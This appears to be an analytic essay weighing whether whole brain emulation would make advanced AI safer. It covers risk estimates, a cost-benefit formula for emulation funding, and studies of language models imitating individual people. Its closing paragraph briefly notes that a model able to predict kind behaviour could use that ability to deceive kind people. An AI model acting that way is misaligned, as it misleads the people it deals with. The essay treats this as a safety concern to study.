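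In Eth's J-shaped curve, safety falls at first as machines become more like a human brain, then rises steeply when the resemblance is very close. Eth drew the curve from the arguments, not from data, and it doesn't show how close to a real brain a copy must be before safety starts to rise.

Eth answers the problem of two transitions by arguing that ems would make the arrival of designed AI less dangerous. Ems would think faster than people, and in Hanson's account most would also be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes. If a team of ems couldn't build a safe designed AI, Eth argues, biological humans would be even less likely to succeed. That is true if both teams have equal time, but ems would also speed up their competitors' work on designed AI, and Eth admits that a more competitive economy could lead firms to neglect safety. Salamon took a similar position in *Whole Brain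 Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk about joint work with Shulman. She said that ems might help people build safe AI, though they were not a stable resting point.

Some invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. Suppose designed AI built by humans carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, and the arrival of ems carries a 10 percent risk. Going through ems is then safer only if they reduce the later risk from designed AI to below about 22 percent. Suppose they reduce it to 15 percent, making the total risk on this path 23.5 percent. If brain-inspired AI carries a 50 percent risk, a push for emulation must produce ems rather than brain-inspired AI more than three times in four to be the safer choice. Both sides have sensible arguments, but nobody knows the real probabilities well enough to say which is right.

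Eth hoped to improve the odds by funding tools that help emulation more than brain-inspired AI. He proposed tiny probes that could record what happens inside the synapses of a living brain. Emulation needs this detail, while brain-inspired AI mostly needs general principles. But by Eth's own account of brain-inspired AI, the same probes would help scientists work out how neural circuits function, so they would not favor emulation by much.

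*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* extends Bostrom's worry to every stage of the work. A project that solved "anywhere between 5% and 95%" of the problem would have produced partial emulations, such as an accurate long-term model of one neuron or a small piece of cortex. AI companies are better equipped to use these than emulation researchers are to complete a whole brain. Flourish, a company that has raised $500 million, already hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm". The essay also argues that a secret project would probably leak before it built a complete emulation.

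In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, one reader mostly agrees but makes an exception for mapping whole-brain connectomes. The author is a little sympathetic, because a wiring map doesn't reveal how the brain learns. But an emulation has to learn, so the safest part of the research isn't enough to build one, and the author fears the rest of the work.

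So far, neuroscience has given AI developers little to use. The essay attributes this to brain emulation not having progressed far enough yet. By the LessWrong estimate, spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. Brain-inspired AI also looks less likely to come first than it did in 2014, because trained AI has improved so quickly without much help from brain research. The danger would return if governments stopped the development of trained AI. In Bradley and Saad's story, governments ban more advanced AI models after a series of disasters, but the ban doesn't cover emulation research. Such a ban might not cover brain-inspired AI either.

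### Hardware, security and openness

The timing of emulation could affect its safety even if no other kind of machine intelligence came first. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation is probably safer if it arrives sooner, while computers are slower. If each em needs a warehouse of expensive chips, there will be few ems at first, and institutions will have time to adapt. If emulation arrives after decades of further progress in hardware, somebody could start millions of fast ems in a week. Computers are still slow enough that each em would need 20,000 chips, but scanning and neuroscience aren't ready.

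Eckersley and Sandberg argue more tentatively that it may be safer to scan brains before scientists fully understand them, because there would then be more ems at the start. Many people's scans could already be on file when the functional model was ready, so the first ems would be less likely to all be copies of the laboratory's owner.

Eckersley and Sandberg link the risk of brain emulation to computer security. An emulation, or em, is a very large file, and whoever steals it could run it as a slave or alter it. A thief who can seize other people's computers can also run an army of ems without paying for hardware. Eckersley and Sandberg think that if owners can protect their computers, emulation would be comparatively safe and researchers should publish their methods and software. If computers are impossible to secure, publishing could make things worse.

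Their tentative advice for open research conflicts with Bostrom's concern about brain-inspired AI. Publishing the methods would keep one group from monopolising emulations, but would also give AI companies every useful discovery along the way. The advice is sound only if a monopoly would be more dangerous than brain-inspired AI.

### What $100 million would buy

The LessWrong essay estimates how much early funding would help, assuming that AI capable of finishing the development of emulations arrives before emulations do. Without restrictions, this AI would keep improving while the emulations were being built, and by the time they were ready, they could influence little. Early funding therefore helps only if the world stops developing more advanced AI and the pause might end before the emulations are ready.

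Suppose the pause has the same chance, *h*, of collapsing each month, and that building an em takes *T* months. If early funding saves *Δ* months, the chance that those months make the difference is roughly

*h* × *Δ* × e^(−*hT*)

The last factor is the chance that the pause survives the construction period, and *h* × *Δ* is the chance that it collapses during the time saved. The author sets *T* at 12 months and *Δ* at 0.3 months, or about nine days.

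| Average length of the pause | Chance that the early funding makes the difference |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 0.9% |
| 3 years | 0.6% |
| 10 years | 0.2% |

With or without the funding, a short pause usually ends before the ems are ready, and a long one usually lasts until they are. The chance is greatest when the average pause is as long as the construction period, but even then it is only 0.3 / (2.718 × 12), or 0.92 percent. The author uses 0.3 percent as a more typical value.

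The arithmetic is correct, so the result depends on the estimate that the extra money would save 0.3 months. If capable AI is five years away, the author expects the whole field to spend $250 million before then and to save one month of later work. An extra $100 million would be about 30 percent of the new total, so the author credits it with saving 0.3 months. The one-month estimate is a guess, based on the author's view that capable AI would redo most of the earlier research and that nobody can work out the functional model without such AI anyway. If the field's work saved six months instead, the best case would rise from 0.9 to 5.5 percent.

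The guess is reasonable if the pause begins after capable AI exists, since that AI could still help to build ems. If the pause began earlier, people would have to do most of the research themselves, as in Emma's world, and less of the early work would be wasted. If emulation would otherwise take 25 years and early funding saved two of those years, the best case would be about 3 percent. But the pause would then have to last for decades.

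The author multiplies the 0.3 percent by three further guesses:

- There is a 10 percent chance that ems would be useful for safety at all.
- If they would be, there is a 10 percent chance that the world agrees on a pause.
- If both hold, having ems before the pause collapses reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points.

By this estimate, $100 million reduces the risk by about three in a million. Three in a million of the world's eight billion people is about 24,000 lives, so each life saved costs roughly $4,000, which most governments would consider very cheap. The essay's conclusion that the investment is probably not worthwhile is therefore a judgment that other ways of reducing the risk from AI are cheaper still.

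The author thinks a smaller investment of $10 million might be good enough because it would save 0.15 months. But that figure is inconsistent with the method used for $100 million, which gives only about 0.04 months for $10 million, based on its share of the field's spending. At that rate, the smaller investment is hardly better value per dollar than the larger one.

People who still favour funding emulation research mostly point to benefits that don't require a finished em. Schons values brain models as scientific tools because researchers can manipulate them as freely as any program while keeping the realism of a nervous system. Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI* suggests that emulation could teach people enough about human nature to help them align AI. A contributor to *Digital people could make AI safer* concedes that ems have only a small chance of coming first, but hopes that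 the neuroscience will lead much sooner to fast connections between brains and computers. These are good reasons to fund neuroscience but weaker reasons to expect safer AI, because the research would have to produce results within the few years that many forecasters now expect it to take to build very capable AI.

### What language models already supply

Emulation may no longer be necessary to give machines a good understanding of human values. According to the LessWrong essay, language models trained on human writing "already encode a rich model of human values and moral reasoning". Researchers can also interview and study living people without cutting up their brains. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is more sceptical, arguing that imitating people fairly accurately is much easier than building something that responds to new situations as a human would.

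In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested how well language models imitate particular people. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person would. The models matched about 69 percent of the participants' answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81 percent of their own earlier answers, so the models did 85 percent as well as the participants did. The participants also reproduced the results of four out of five experiments, and the models reproduced the same four.

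Much of the 85 percent score does not depend on the interviews. Models given only a few facts, such as a person's age, sex and politics, scored about 71 percent on the same scale, and many answers are common enough to guess without an interview. In games about sharing money and trusting strangers, which are closer to the behaviour that matters for safety, the interviews gave no clear advantage.

A harder test is whether a model captures how one person differs from another. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University tested "digital twins", language models that had each received one person's answers to hundreds of questions. Across 19 new studies, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they were modeled on averaged about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's.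 Newer models may do better, but a correlation of 0.2 is far too low for making copies of a trusted colleague.

Other researchers have trained models to behave like people in general. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) further trained an existing language model on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on more accurately than specialised psychological models did. It also did well on some tasks outside its training data.

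Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues replied in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that good predictions don't show that the model works the way a mind does. People can usually repeat back about seven digits, but Centaur could repeat far longer lists. A model can therefore match people's choices in familiar experiments and still lack an ordinary human limit. This is a serious weakness for safety, because a powerful AI would often face situations that no experiment had covered.

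None of these tests measures a model's motives. A model that can predict what a kind person would do can use the prediction to act kindly or to deceive a kind person. A faithful emulation of a kind person would have the motive to be kind as well as the knowledge of how. Developers have to train that motive into a language model, then check that it lasts when the model becomes more capable or is used in situations its training didn't cover.
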